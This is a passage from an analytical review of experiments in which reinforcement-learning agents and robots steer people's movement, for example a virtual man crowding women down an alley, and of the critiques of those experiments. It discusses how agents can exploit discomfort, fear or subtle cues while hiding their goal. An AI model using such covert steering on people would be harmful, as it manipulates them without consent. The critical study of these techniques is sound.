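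Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference between the Intimate and Random groups. The Social group's advantage over the Random group is less certain. Kastanis and Slater had predicted its direction, which could justify a one-sided test, and that test gives a p-value of 0.03. The difference between nine arrivals and six could easily be luck. Any evidence that coming within intimate distance made the character more effective is in how fast people moved, not in how many arrived.

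Six women backed down an entire alley even though a man never came closer to them than 1.2 m. Many of them would have found that distance too close already, because people in the survey of 42 countries wanted an average of 1.35 m between themselves and a stranger.

### Participants who outpaced the character

The timing of its actions limited the character to roughly 0.5 m/s, since the fastest it could advance was to walk 2 m in 1.5 seconds and then pause for about 2.4 seconds. It started 10 m in front of the participant, and the target was 27 m behind her, so it had 37 m to cover.

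The fastest woman in the Intimate group reached the target in 40 seconds. The character could cover about 20 m in that time, so it must have been some 16 m behind her. In 60 seconds it could cover about 31 m, so even the women who arrived around then were several metres ahead of it. About half of the group outpaced the character in this way. These women cannot have been stepping away from new intrusions into their personal space all the way down the alley.

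These participants may have leaned back when the character first came close and then kept leaning. Or they may have decided they would feel more comfortable somewhere else and left, as the instruction allowed. In both cases, the character's approach could still have prompted them to move, but the agent would not have been pushing them back one step at a time.

It also changes what the agent could have learned. A 40-second run allows about ten actions and a 60-second run about 15, which is not many for a table with 24 entries. If a woman kept retreating while the character was far behind, the agent received a positive reward for whatever it was doing, including standing idle. It could not distinguish a retreat it had caused from one already under way.

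The learning still made some difference. The random character had the same six actions and could come just as close, but it moved only one woman to the target. An agent that keeps doing the first thing that works has an advantage over a character that approaches someone and then often walks away again.

### The missing fixed rule

The random character was a weak baseline, however. It walked forward and backward equally often, so on average it made no net progress. In seven minutes it could take about 85 actions, which would typically leave it about 12 m ahead of or behind its starting point if nothing was in its way. It would have had to advance about 36 m to stay close behind a retreating participant until she reached the target. It was almost certain to fail, and the one woman in that group who reached the target probably walked much of the way of her own accord.

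Kastanis and Slater tested whether the learning agent would do better than random choice, and it did. None of their three groups met a character that walked forward by a fixed rule, so they could not tell whether the agent needed to learn at all.

Kastanis and Slater could easily have written such a rule, because they expected closeness to work from the start. A character that walked 2 m forward at every opportunity would not have spent turns learning that walking backwards doesn't work. If the participant kept giving way, it would have arrived next to the target in a little over 70 seconds, less than half the mean time fitted to the Intimate group.

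Learning could still help because, as Kastanis and Slater point out, people respond differently and one person's responses may change during a run. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to both. A character that only marches forward has no other way to move a woman who stands her ground at 0.38 m, whereas a learning agent might back off, wave and try again. This is plausible, but Kastanis and Slater did not show that it happened. The agent failed with one woman in the Intimate group and four in the Social group, and the results do not indicate that it moved anyone a simpler character would not have.

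The pilot runs don't show that a fixed rule would also have failed. Walking and standing were not enough for the learning agent, so the researchers had to add the wave. The agent got stranded because it was still trying out actions. Far from the participant, every action earned the same −1, so the values in its table did not favor walking forward. A character programmed to walk forward would have closed the gap anyway.

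Two more groups would have settled whether the agent was effective because it adapted to each individual. One group could have faced a character that waved at distances beyond 7.6 m and otherwise walked forward. The other could have faced a character that replayed its actions from an earlier woman's run, with the same mix of waves and steps as a learning agent but no response to what the new participant did. If women in the replay group had arrived just as often, adaptation could not have been the reason the agent was effective.

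### A narrow alley and a male stranger

Nobody could get past the character, which might suggest that the method was bound to succeed. Kastanis and Slater reply that participants could always do nothing, and that 14 of the 30 women did not reach the target. This is a fair defence of the comparison between the three groups, because they all met the character in the same alley. But the success rate of nine in ten may depend on the alley, where someone who felt crowded could relieve the discomfort only by moving in the direction that earned the agent its reward. Slater himself calls this "a very simple 1D problem". On an open pavement, that person could have stepped aside, walked around the character or turned and left by another route.

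The women may also have been afraid of the man. Kastanis and Slater acknowledge this possibility and say they cannot rule it out. They argue that if so, the agent would have exploited fear instead of proxemics in some participants, and their main idea would still hold. They add that the difference between the Intimate and Social groups suggests that proxemics was at work.

The first part of that reply is sound, because the reward depended only on where the participant went, so any response that moved her backwards would have worked. The second part is weaker. A frightening man is more frightening at 0.38 m than at 1.2 m, so fear would produce the same difference between the groups. Separating the effects of fear and personal space would require changing something that affects only one of them, such as by using a female character or one that looked harmless.

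Every participant was a woman and the character was always a man. The researchers chose women because 85% of the students on their campus were female. Studying only one sex was sensible with ten people per group, but the experiment provides no evidence about how men would have responded, or how women would have responded to a female character. If the participants moved largely because they were afraid of a strange man, the method might be considerably less effective with other pairings.

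### Distance and leaning in a headset

People in headsets often underestimate distances. Kastanis and Slater cite studies in which participants judged distances of 3 to 15 m to be only 70% to 90% of their true length. They argue that this can only have helped the agent, since a character that looks closer than it is should make people back away sooner. They add that personal space begins at 1.2 m, which is closer than the distances tested in most of those studies, and that exact distances are probably not critical.

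Headsets have improved since then, but the problem remains. In *Distance Perception in the Oculus Quest and Oculus Quest 2*, 93 people judged the distance to a red square on the floor, 1 to 5 m away, in either a real classroom or a virtual copy of it. Participants either named the distance or closed their eyes and walked to where they thought the square was. Across both headsets and both methods, they judged virtual distances to be 74% of their true length on average. In the real classroom, their judgments averaged 94% of the true distance when they named it and 88% when they walked.

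If people in the alley misjudged distance to the same degree, a man standing 1.2 m from someone in the Social group would have looked about 0.9 m away, which is well inside Hall's personal zone despite the group's name. That could help explain why so many women in this group retreated. It would also mean that the experiment did not really compare intrusion with no intrusion.

However, Connolly and colleagues review studies in which people judged nearby distances in virtual reality fairly accurately or even overestimated them. One study found overestimates from 55 cm and another from 100 cm, while a third found significant underestimates close to the body. A character at 0.38 m could therefore have looked a little further away than it was. The claim that misjudged distance can only have helped the agent is too strong. This uncertainty does not affect the count of women who reached the target,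 but it is a reason not to treat 0.38 m or 1.2 m as the distance at which people start to give way.

The women in the alley moved by leaning while keeping their feet still, so some of them may also have gone further back than they intended. Walking gives people feedback from their muscles and sense of balance, and Connolly and colleagues note that people judge how far they have travelled less well without it.

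Moving by leaning also makes it easy to retreat. When somebody comes too close, people often pull their head and shoulders back without moving their feet. On a street, this shifts the body by a few centimetres, and the person stays in the same place. In the virtual alley, the same movement could carry a participant backwards for as long as she held it, and the agent received a reward of at least 1 for any retreat. Women who had to take real steps might have recoiled from the character just as readily without getting anywhere near the target.

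## Can learning agents steer people with other cues?

The agent in the alley relied on people's dislike of a stranger who stands too close, but its learning method is not specific to personal space. It could in principle exploit any reaction that a designer can provoke and measure, and there may be many of these. Slater (2023), in *Meeting Yourself and Others in VR*, treats personal space as an example of a general rule that people behave socially in virtual reality much as they do elsewhere. Since the alley experiment, researchers have designed agents to make people dodge, step into a fight and take part in a discussion.

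### Dodging instead of backing away

Rovira and Slater (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning as a tool to make people move*, extended the method from moving people along a line to moving them across a floor. Their agent aimed virtual projectiles so that people who dodged them ended up at a chosen spot.

Equilibrium theory does not apply to a projectile, because it has no eyes or sex and people don't feel too intimate with it. They dodge it to avoid being hit. An agent could therefore steer people without social cues, using only their tendency to avoid collisions, as long as they do so reliably enough for the agent to learn from. This does not establish why the women in the alley moved.

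The second dimension makes the agent's task harder. In the alley, every retreat led towards the target, so the agent could ignore where the participant was. On an open floor, a retreat can also lead away from the target, so the agent needs some information about where the person is in relation to the target, and actions that push in different directions. Distinguishing eight possible target directions would have increased the alley agent's table from 24 entries to 192, even with the same six actions.

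Dodging also hides the agent's goal fairly well. Someone who dodges a projectile knows why she moved, so she has no reason to wonder whether the shots are steering her. But projectiles suit few situations other than games.

A virtual pedestrian would fit into more scenes. *Redirected walk-in-place para realidad virtual inmersiva usando machine learning* (2021), a bachelor's thesis at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, proposed using one to keep the headset wearer safe. Some virtual reality systems let people move by stepping on the spot, which causes less nausea than moving through the scene while the body stays still. But people who cannot see the room tend to creep forward as they step, and may eventually reach the furniture. The thesis set out to use RL to train a character in a virtual crowd to cross the wearer's path, so that the wearer would instinctively move back towards the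 middle of the clear area.

This is a harder test than the alley, where the participant's feet stayed still and leaning moved only her viewpoint, because the wearer has to take a real step in the right direction. Nelson and colleagues found that people adjust their path around virtual bodies, but people can also respond by slowing down or stopping, which would leave this wearer just as close to the furniture. If the wearer were startled into stepping the wrong way, the system would do more harm than good. The thesis's abstract presents the system as something to build in whole or in part and to analyse later. It gives no results from users, so it shows that someone saw a protective use for this kind of steering, but not that the steering works.

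### Drawing bystanders into a fight

Rovira and Slater next tried to get people to approach a simulated attack. Psychologists have long disagreed about when bystanders help the victim of an attack. Bibb Latané and John Darley argued that each person feels less responsible when others are present. Other researchers put more weight on whether the bystander and the victim belong to the same group, such as the supporters of one football club. Nobody can ethically stage a violent attack in front of unsuspecting people, so Slater's group had been staging one in virtual reality.

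For *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, Rovira and Slater recruited 45 men who supported Arsenal, a London club. Each man stood in a room about 3 m across, with three walls and a floor that served as screens. He spent two minutes alone in a virtual bar before a virtual man in an Arsenal shirt came in and chatted with him about the club. Another man then accused the fan of staring at him and grew more and more aggressive. After two minutes and 12 seconds, the aggressor pushed the fan against a wall and the scene faded out. Almost all of this followed a script, and the participant could not change how the argument went.

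The agent controlled only three cues:

| Cue | What happened |
|---|---|
| Victim's glance | The victim looked at the participant for 2 s |
| Attacker's glance | The attacker looked at the participant for 2 s |
| Bystander's remark | Another man in the bar said something like "Someone needs to do something about this!" |

The agent chose the first cue four seconds into the argument and another every ten seconds, for a total of 13. Its state was the participant's distance from the midpoint between the two men, in three bands: under 0.5 m, 0.5 to 1 m, and over 1 m. With three cues to choose from in each band, its table had nine entries.

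The agent received a reward of 1 if the participant spoke to any of the characters before the next cue, and another 1 if he intervened physically, for example by reaching out, waving or stepping between the two men. If he did neither, it received −0.1. In the alley a computer could calculate the reward from the participant's position, but here a researcher watched through an overhead camera and pressed a key whenever they saw an intervention. The experiment only partly tested whether the agent could move people, because it received the same reward for a shout across the bar as for a step towards the attacker.

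Thirteen cues are too few for the agent to learn much about one person, so Rovira and Slater carried what it learned from each group of men over to the next. With the first 15 men, the agent picked every cue at random. Rovira and Slater averaged the 15 resulting tables and started the agent from that average with each of the next 15 men, when it was meant to pick at random 66% of the time. They repeated this for the last 15 men, with random picks set to 33%. A random pick can also land on the cue that looks best, so that cue should have made up about 33%, 56% and 78% of the choices in the three groups.

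The learning method was Watkins's Q(λ). The discount factor was 1, compared with 0.15 in the alley, so an intervention counted the same no matter when it happened.

| Group | Choices actually random | Estimated chance of a response to each cue | 95% credible interval | Expected responses out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.60 | 5.5 |
| Second | 72% | 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.76 | 7.9 |
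| Third | 33% | 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 9.1 |

A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. The most common result was no intervention in the first group and an intervention after each of the 13 cues in the third. The model gives a 98% probability that the third group was more responsive than the first, and a 93% probability that the second group was.

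### Did the agent cause the rise?

The third group may have been more responsive for reasons unrelated to learning. Because each group inherited its starting table from the one before, the groups had to run in order, so anything else that changed during the study changed along with the amount of learning. Students may have told one another about the fight in the bar, and Arsenal's results may have improved. The researcher at the keyboard may have become quicker to count something as an intervention, and probably knew which group was taking part. In an earlier study of the same scene, two researchers had independently coded the interventions from video recordings. Rovira and Slater could have addressed most of these problems, while keeping the inherited tables, by including some men who received random cues in the later groups.

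The intervals are wide because the men differed so much. The fitted model gives each man his own probability of responding, and these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, so many men intervened after nearly every cue or after hardly any. In a group of 15, replacing four men who never intervene with four who always do would raise the average by 0.27, which is almost the whole difference between the first group and the third. The model accounts for chance differences in which men are in each group, but with 15 men per group these differences can be large. The intervals for the second and third groups overlap for roughly three quarters of their length, and there is little evidence that the increase in learning between those two groups made any difference.

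Rovira and Slater also estimated how much each cue contributed:

| Cue | Weight | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's glance | 0.59 | 0.33 to 0.84 |
| Attacker's glance | 0.29 | 0.05 to 0.54 |
| Bystander's remark | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.34 |

Their model requires the three cues' weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. Each cue would get 0.33, the lower end of the interval for the victim's glance, if all three were equally effective or if all three were useless. The weights can therefore rank the cues, but they cannot show that any of them worked better than no cue.

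The model adds each weight to the log-odds of a response, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a man responds to the chance that he doesn't. The weight for the victim's glance is 0.47 higher than the weight for the bystander's remark, so a man who responds to half of the remarks would respond to about 62% of the glances.

That advantage is too small to explain the difference between the groups. With random choice, the average weight of a cue is 0.33. If the victim's glance made up 78% of the cues in the third group and the other two cues shared the rest, the average weight there was about 0.51. This increase would raise the response rate from 0.42 to roughly 0.46, but the observed rate was 0.70. Even if the victim's glance had a weight of 1, the model's maximum, the rate would reach only about 0.53.

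The agent may have contributed to the result, but it is at least as likely that the third group contained more men who were willing to step in. The glance may have been more powerful than the estimate suggests, because the rule that the weights must add up to 1 also limits how far apart they can be. The agent may also have learned which cue worked best at which distance, or several glances in a row may have had more effect than the same number spread among other cues.

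The reward may also have hindered the agent's learning. Anyone who stayed within half a metre of the two men automatically counted as intervening physically. Once a participant was that close, the agent received a reward for almost any cue it chose, so it could not learn which cue had brought him there or which would keep him there.

Rovira and Slater point out that, with only three cues, they could have chosen cues at random and counted the responses to each instead of using RL. They still see two advantages in RL. In a set-up this simple, it seems to need fewer participants than a factorial experiment, which tests each combination of cues on a separate group. They leave open whether more cues would require a huge amount of data. RL can also adapt when different groups respond to different cues. The study could not confirm either advantage, because it included no factorial experiment for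 comparison and all 45 participants were male fans of the same club.

### A glance that had no effect before

There is good reason to expect the victim's glance to work, because a bystander may hold back when he doesn't know whether anyone wants his help, and a look from the victim can settle that. Rovira and Slater cite a 1980 experiment in which a woman dropped a stack of computer cards in the street. Men walking past were far more likely to stop if she asked them to help. The attacker's look is harder to interpret, since it might be a warning to stay out, and most of the bystander's remarks addressed nobody in particular.

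However, the group had already tested the glance and found nothing. Slater, Rovira and colleagues (2013), in *Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment*, used much the same scene with 40 male Arsenal supporters and no learning. For half of them the script made the victim look towards the participant from time to time, and for the other half it did not. The victim was an Arsenal fan for half of each group and a general football enthusiast for the rest. These are the average numbers of interventions by the 38 men whose recordings survived:

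| | Victim did not look | Victim looked |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal, all participants | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Physical, all participants | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Verbal, victim an Arsenal fan | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Physical, victim an Arsenal fan | 6.8 | 6.1 |

All four averages were lower when the victim looked, though the differences could easily be due to chance. His shirt mattered more, as men made an average of 6.5 physical interventions when it marked him as a fellow Arsenal fan and 2.3 when it did not (P = 0.02).

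Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the victim had looked at them wanting help. The average was 4.0 among those he never looked at and 3.3 among those he did, another difference that could be due to chance, so their belief had little to do with what the character did. But when the victim was an Arsenal fan, men who held this belief more strongly intervened more often. Slater and colleagues found no such pattern when he was not a fan. The belief may have prompted the men to act, but they gave their ratings afterwards, and intervening could well have led them to remember the victim as having appealed to them.

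The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. In the later one, every participant received 13 cues, so the analysis could only compare the cues with one another. The victim's glance could work better than a vague remark or a stare from the attacker and still work no better than giving no cues. A fourth group that received no cues would have tested this.

If the belief is what counts, a subtle glance is a poor cue for an agent to use, because people can overlook it much more easily than a character walking up to them in an alley. The agent's table records that the victim looked, whether or not the participant noticed, so the agent would be learning from many glances that participants missed.

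### Scripted mimicry and altered gaze

Experiments without learning agents provide better evidence that subtle nonverbal cues can influence people in virtual reality. In *Digital Chameleons* (2005), Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee had a computer-controlled figure present an argument to people in headsets. The figure copied some participants' head movements after a four-second delay, while for others it replayed the head movements of an earlier participant. People found the mimicking figure more persuasive and rated it more favourably, although they generally did not notice the mimicry.

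The replay makes this a strong comparison because both figures moved their heads like a real person, but only one responded to the participant in front of it. The difference between them must therefore come from that response.

In another 2005 experiment, Bailenson and other colleagues had a presenter read a persuasive passage to two listeners in a shared virtual room. Their software could alter the presenter's head movements separately for each listener, so that each saw the presenter looking only at them, which is impossible in a physical room. Women agreed with the passage more in this condition than in the other gaze conditions.

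In both experiments, a fixed rule produced the cue, and the cue affected people's opinions rather than their movement. A designer who already knows that mimicry works can write such a rule without RL. An agent that had to discover mimicry would have a harder task than the agent in the alley, which receives a reward within seconds of a person's retreat, many times in a single run. A listener reports her opinion only once, at the end, so an agent learning mimicry would have to work out which of several hundred small head movements had affected it, and would probably need many listeners.

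A learning agent might also weaken its influence while it learns. In a study of 50 people published in *Science Robotics* in 2026, an expressive robot lost more than half of its influence after it made errors. The study didn't test exploration by a learning agent, but exploration involves trying actions that often turn out badly. If people see these as blunders, a cue that would have worked at the start may no longer work by the time the agent settles on it.

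### An agent that moderates meetings

GuestXR, a European project with Slater as its scientific coordinator, tried to apply this kind of learning to groups. Eurecat, the technology centre that ran the project, describes an agent called the Guest that joins meetings in virtual or augmented reality. The Guest is supposed to notice when someone is left out, balance speaking time and calm conflicts.

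The original plan resembled the alley on a larger scale. According to the *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, the agent would choose from a list of ready-made actions and learn from whether each moved the meeting closer to its goal or further away. Learning this way would have taken far more meetings than anyone could hold, so the team built simulations of people who follow rules from social science, for the agent to practise on first. The team developed the reinforcement learning in two simulated social dilemmas, where each person gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all of them are. By mid-2024 it had also built and tested an application to encourage participation in small meetings.

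By then, the project had changed its plan because language models could give virtual characters lines that fitted the conversation, which a list of ready-made actions could not. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* describes the final system, completed by the end of 2025, as a combination of RL, simulations and language models. The project tried its technology in discussions of conflict, a game about scarce resources, meetings for people with hearing impairments, and recreated protests in Warsaw and Hong Kong. At the closing event in Brussels, the Guest introduced itself as an AI agent and moderated a round table.

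GuestXR therefore produced a working moderator, though not necessarily one that improves meetings. CORDIS's *Turning extended reality into a space for social good* mentions positive results, but neither it nor the project's other public summaries give figures for how much more the quiet participants spoke or how many quarrels ended sooner. Even a measured improvement would not show that RL was responsible, because a language model instructed to chair fairly might do just as well without learning from the meetings it attends.

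The reward is also harder to define than in the alley. Speaking time is easy to measure, but an agent rewarded for equalising it could learn to interrupt talkative people even when they had more to contribute. A constructive tone is closer to the project's goal but much harder to measure.

The Guest works more openly than the man in the alley. Slater describes its role as facilitating the conversation, not controlling it. The project's reports call its influence non-coercive because people who join a meeting implicitly agree to its purpose, though these people may not expect the methods an agent uses to achieve that purpose.

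Slater's group has also used an RL agent that asks for agreement at every step. In *The Role of Sensorimotor Contingencies and Eye Scanpath Entropy in Presence*, Küçüktütüncü, Macia-Varela and colleagues had 26 people watch a virtual string quartet while an agent proposed one change at a time, such as a sharper picture, sound that came from the right direction or a different colour scheme. Participants could accept or refuse each change, and the agent learned which proposals people were likely to accept. They accepted improvements to vision, sound and head tracking more readily than changes of colour. Sessions lasted 10 to 20 minutes, ending within that range once a participant had refused eight proposals in a row. The alley agent could not have asked for permission like this without telling the women which way it wanted them to go.

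## Do people give way to robots in physical settings?

Unlike a virtual character, a robot can bump into people. Most of the evidence on how people react to robots comes from ones that follow a script, run ordinary navigation software or are controlled by a person. As with scripted virtual characters, this evidence can show how people react, but not whether an agent would learn to use the reaction.

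### A robot in an exit corridor

Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, tested whether one robot could slow down a whole group. Groups of 11 people, who did not know the purpose of the experiment, walked towards an exit along a marked strip 10 m long and 4 m wide at the Stevens Institute of Technology. A small wheeled robot moved from side to side across their path without reacting to anyone.

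The researchers compared a slow robot, a fast robot and no robot, both with people told to walk normally and with people told to walk faster. They repeated each of the six combinations three times. The robot's speed rose and fell smoothly as it crossed, peaking at 0.2 m/s in the slow condition and 0.8 m/s in the fast one.

People walked more slowly on average when the robot was present, and even more slowly when it moved faster. The slowdown was greater among people told to hurry, and it was clearest near the robot's path. Some people also swerved. In three example tracks, the walkers began to change direction about 2 m before they reached the robot's path.

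Chen and colleagues did not test a parked robot, but the slow one came close. It took about 31 seconds to cross the strip, while someone walking at 1.2 m/s would cover the full 10 m in about eight. People slowed down more with the fast robot, which suggests that they reacted to its movement as well as its size. The evidence is weaker than 33 walks per condition might suggest, because one cautious walker in a group can slow everyone behind her and the researchers compared the speeds without a significance test.

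Chen and colleagues want to use this effect in evacuations, where a rushing crowd can jam an exit and get out more slowly than a calm one. They had already proposed a controller that would learn how to move the robot. Their experiment supports the controller's assumption that a robot can change people's speed without touching them. It does not show that a robot can change where people go, because everyone was already heading for the door.

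### Delivery robots on the pavement

Unlike the walkers in the corridor experiment, people who meet a delivery robot on the street have not agreed to take part in anything. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, studied these meetings in two English towns, Milton Keynes and Northampton. Over three days, they filmed about 12 hours of video of Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robots, which stand about knee-high and weigh around 35 kg. Pelikan also spent a week watching robots in Tallinn, Estonia, to check what her colleagues had seen.

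Most people hardly seemed to notice the robots, yet they made small adjustments that let the robots through. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another, caught between a robot and a lamp post, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley to widen the gap and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. Pelikan and colleagues argue that robots get through streets partly because people make way for them, and that designers overlook this work.

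The robots also did some of the avoiding, by stopping and turning. In the encounter with the trolley, the robot stopped before the worker had finished making room. Pelikan and colleagues chose clips to illustrate what they saw and did not count how many people gave way, so their study shows that people routinely make such adjustments, but not how reliably. Attempts to count these adjustments are still small. Marohn recorded 25 observations in West Hollywood, looking for people who veered, stopped or changed speed, and concluded that a larger study was needed.

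Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, found a more one-sided pattern in Seoul, where people consistently gave way to delivery robots and the robots rarely moved to avoid them. They walked alongside the robots during the robots' working hours for a week in each of two districts. When someone was in the way, a robot would often play a car horn or a recorded female voice making the polite request in the paper's title.

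The robots played these sounds only when a person blocked the path. Cheon and Shin never heard the robots play them at banners, delivery boxes, dogs or other robots. This steering is scripted and depends on people understanding that they should move.

In the Seoul study, people still stepped aside in districts where robots had been running for more than a year. Cheon and Shin chose these districts to reduce the effect of novelty. Some people in the busier district may have been new to the robots, since about 650,000 people pass through it each day, but the quieter one drew mostly residents and people who worked nearby.

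In both countries, people's detours were brief. The two pedestrians who squeezed past the lamp post did so within a seven-second clip. People on a pavement are heading somewhere and can carry on once the robot is out of the way, unlike the women who backed down the virtual alley. A robot might move someone further with many small pushes, but none of these studies tested that.

### Giving way without personal space

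People in Seoul kept their distance from each other but not from the robots. They touched the robots, fiddled with their antennas and opened the food compartments of those parked outside restaurants. So the robots' closeness did not seem to bother people, even though they gave way to the robots.

This separates collision avoidance from discomfort at being close, which occurred together in the alley. If people on pavements react mainly to an expected collision, an agent could not make someone retreat just by parking a delivery robot beside her. It would have to keep moving the robot into her path, and she could step aside or wait.

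Other studies suggest that some robots can make people uncomfortable by coming close. Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues (2023), in *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots*, showed people first-person videos in which either a human or a robot approached. Viewers felt more comfortable when the human approached than when the robot did, and when the approach came from the side rather than the front. This need not contradict the behaviour in Seoul, where the robot that people often chose to touch was standing still. Watching a video is also a weak substitute for having a heavy robot approach in person.

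A robot's gaze can also affect how much distance people keep. In *Human-robot proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) varied how likeable a humanoid robot was and whether it looked at participants. Participants who disliked the robot stayed further away when it looked at them more, as equilibrium theory predicts, but those who liked it kept the same distance either way, which the theory explains less easily. Staring might therefore push back only people who dislike the robot.

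Designers can use such findings to make robots respect personal space or to influence where people position themselves. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, treat respect for personal space as an unspoken social rule that robots should follow. *An empirical framework for human-robot proxemics* (2009) proposes that a robot could use distance measurements to "interpret, predict and manipulate" how people space themselves.

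### Distance, speed and comfort

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, had 32 people walk towards a robot and pass it in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Each person did this 15 times and rated each encounter from 1 to 5.

In 10 of the 15 encounters, navigation software controlled the robot. Both versions of the software calculated an imaginary force that pushed the robot away from people and walls. The basic version worked from distance. The other also took account of the time left before a collision, which the researchers estimate as

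t = d / v

where d is the distance between the robot and the person and v is how fast that distance is shrinking. If they are 2 m apart and closing at 4 m/s, t is half a second. In the remaining five encounters, an operator steered the robot at a fixed speed, although participants believed that it was driving itself.

| Control | Closest distance (mean) | Shortest time to collision (mean) | Comfort (median) |
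|---|---|---|---|
| Software using time to collision | 0.99 m | 1.01 s | 4 |
| Basic software | 0.73 m | 0.58 s | 3 |
| Operator, 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.71 s | 4 |
| Operator, 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 0.53 s | 4 |

The basic software brought the robot closest and got the lowest comfort ratings, as proxemics would suggest. But distance does not explain the other results. Although the medians in the first and third rows don't show it, participants tended to give higher comfort ratings to the slower operator-driven robot than to the one using time to collision, even though it came slightly closer and left them less time. They also rated its movement as smoother, and Jafari and colleagues think this is why they preferred it.

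A minimum distance would therefore be an incomplete safeguard against a robot that uses discomfort to move people. An agent that had to stay a metre away could still approach fast or brake and turn abruptly, though it might have little success in moving people this way. Discomfort lowered the ratings in the hallway, but the robot still got past the walker in all 320 software-controlled encounters. The robot and the walkers steered clear of each other, so we cannot tell from the distances how much room the walkers gave the robot. The participants were also volunteers who tended to trust robots; their trust averaged 3.84 out of 5 before the experiment.

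Jafari and colleagues also proved that these encounters are mathematically stable, meaning that quantities such as the robot's speed stay within fixed limits. Otherwise, a robot reacting to people who are reacting to it might make increasingly extreme movements. The proof assumes that pedestrians can disturb the system only by a limited amount. It concerns physical safety and does not rule out steering, since a robot could herd someone into a corner while keeping its speed within the limits.

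### Moving people by turning

A robot can also move people without approaching them. When people stand and talk, they usually arrange themselves around a shared space that all of them can reach, an arrangement the researcher Adam Kendon called an F-formation. If one person turns towards a painting, the others tend to shift so that the shared space includes it. In *Reconfiguring spatial formation arrangement by robot body orientation*, Kuzuoka, Suzuki and colleagues (2010) found that a robot could bring about the same change by turning its whole body.

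Suzuki had described such an experiment a year earlier in a Japanese research note, *身体ねじりを表現するコミュニケーションロボットに関する研究* (2009). A robot explained two exhibits to one visitor at a time in a room 3.5 m square. For 12 visitors it turned only its head towards the exhibit, for another 12 it turned its head and upper body, and for the last 12 it turned its whole body. Its speech was the same each time. Suzuki checked the video for visitors who changed position, ignoring those who only shifted their weight.

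When the whole robot turned, more visitors moved than when only its head did, and they ended up closer to the exhibit. The difference in how many moved was significant for the first exhibit. The robot drew visitors closer by showing them where to look, without having to make them uncomfortable. But they had come to hear about the exhibits, so they might not have moved for a robot that turned towards a blank wall.

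Karreman, Ludden and colleagues, in *How can a tour guide robot's orientation influence visitors' orientation and formations?*, tried something similar with about 500 visitors to the Royal Alcázar, a palace in Seville. An operator drove a plain wheeled robot to four stops, where it played recorded explanations while facing either the visitors or the thing it was describing:

| | Robot faced visitors (127 explanations) | Robot faced the point of interest (109 explanations) |
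|---|---|---|
| Visitors stood more than 3 m away | 31 (24%) | 17 (16%) |
| Visitors walked towards the robot | 18 (14%) | 25 (23%) |

Karreman and colleagues suggest that the robot's cameras looked like eyes and kept people at a distance. That would fit the finding that people keep further from virtual characters that look at them. But neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, with P-values of about 0.09 and 0.08 on a two-proportion test. The comparison is also uneven, because 63 of the 127 explanations in which the robot faced visitors took place at the first stop, compared with four of the 109 in which it faced a point of interest. Visitors may have hung back at the first stop because they had just come across the robot.

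### Caution, manners and help

A pedestrian may step aside for a robot to avoid being hit, to be polite, or to help it. Pelikan and colleagues filmed examples that suggest all three motives. The person who twisted sideways beside the lamp post was avoiding contact. A window cleaner who saw a robot coming stopped work and made room, as he might have done for a person. Another passer-by interrupted their walk to press the crossing button for a robot.

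A person would probably have hurried through the gap, but the robot slowed down, so the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Pelikan and colleagues point out that making room for a robot does not mean accepting it, and that people expect something in return. If people step aside out of politeness, they might stop if a robot takes advantage of it too often.

Help depends more on what people think of the robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites research on passers-by in Tallinn who freed delivery robots from the snow, which attributed their kindness partly to the robots' cute appearance. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes that such help is ethically problematic because people who rescue a stuck robot are doing unpaid work for a delivery company. The paper also warns that robots can obstruct people with mobility disabilities. A wheelchair user who is willing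 to let a robot through may be unable to get off the kerb.

None of these studies compared the robot with an ordinary trolley of the same size on the same route. Caution would be enough to explain people's behaviour if they made just as much room for the trolley, but manners or helpfulness would probably be part of the explanation if they made more room for the robot. The reason people make room would matter most to an agent when the robot is slow or light enough to be harmless, because people would then have little need for caution.

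### People who stand in the way

Some people interfere with robots instead of giving way to them. In the English street study, children blocked robots while inspecting them, and a pedestrian grabbed and pulled a robot's antenna. However, *Social Type-Aware Navigation Framework for Mobile Robots in Human-Shared Environments* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which children kept further from a robot than adults did, so designers cannot assume that children will always crowd a robot or always avoid it.

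Museum robots have had more trouble. Karreman and colleagues describe a guide robot called Rhino that blew a horn when visitors were in its way. Visitors often responded by standing in front of it until the horn sounded again. People also pressed the emergency stop buttons on other museum robots, which stopped the tours.

Robots in Seoul use a horn to help clear a path, but in a museum a horn encouraged people to block the robot. One likely reason is that museum visitors have more time to play than commuters do. Cheon and Shin noticed a similar change within a single lunch break. Office workers tended to treat the robots as a nuisance on their way to eat, but some patted them on the way back. An agent that had learned from people hurrying to lunch could therefore mispredict how the same people would behave half an hour later.

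Rhino's successor, Minerva, first used a friendly face and voice to ask people to move, then switched to an angry manner if they stayed put. According to Karreman and colleagues, visitors did not cluster in its way as they had with Rhino. Minerva was a different robot with different visitors, so its angry manner may not be the only reason.

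## Do robots trained by reinforcement learning learn to push through people?

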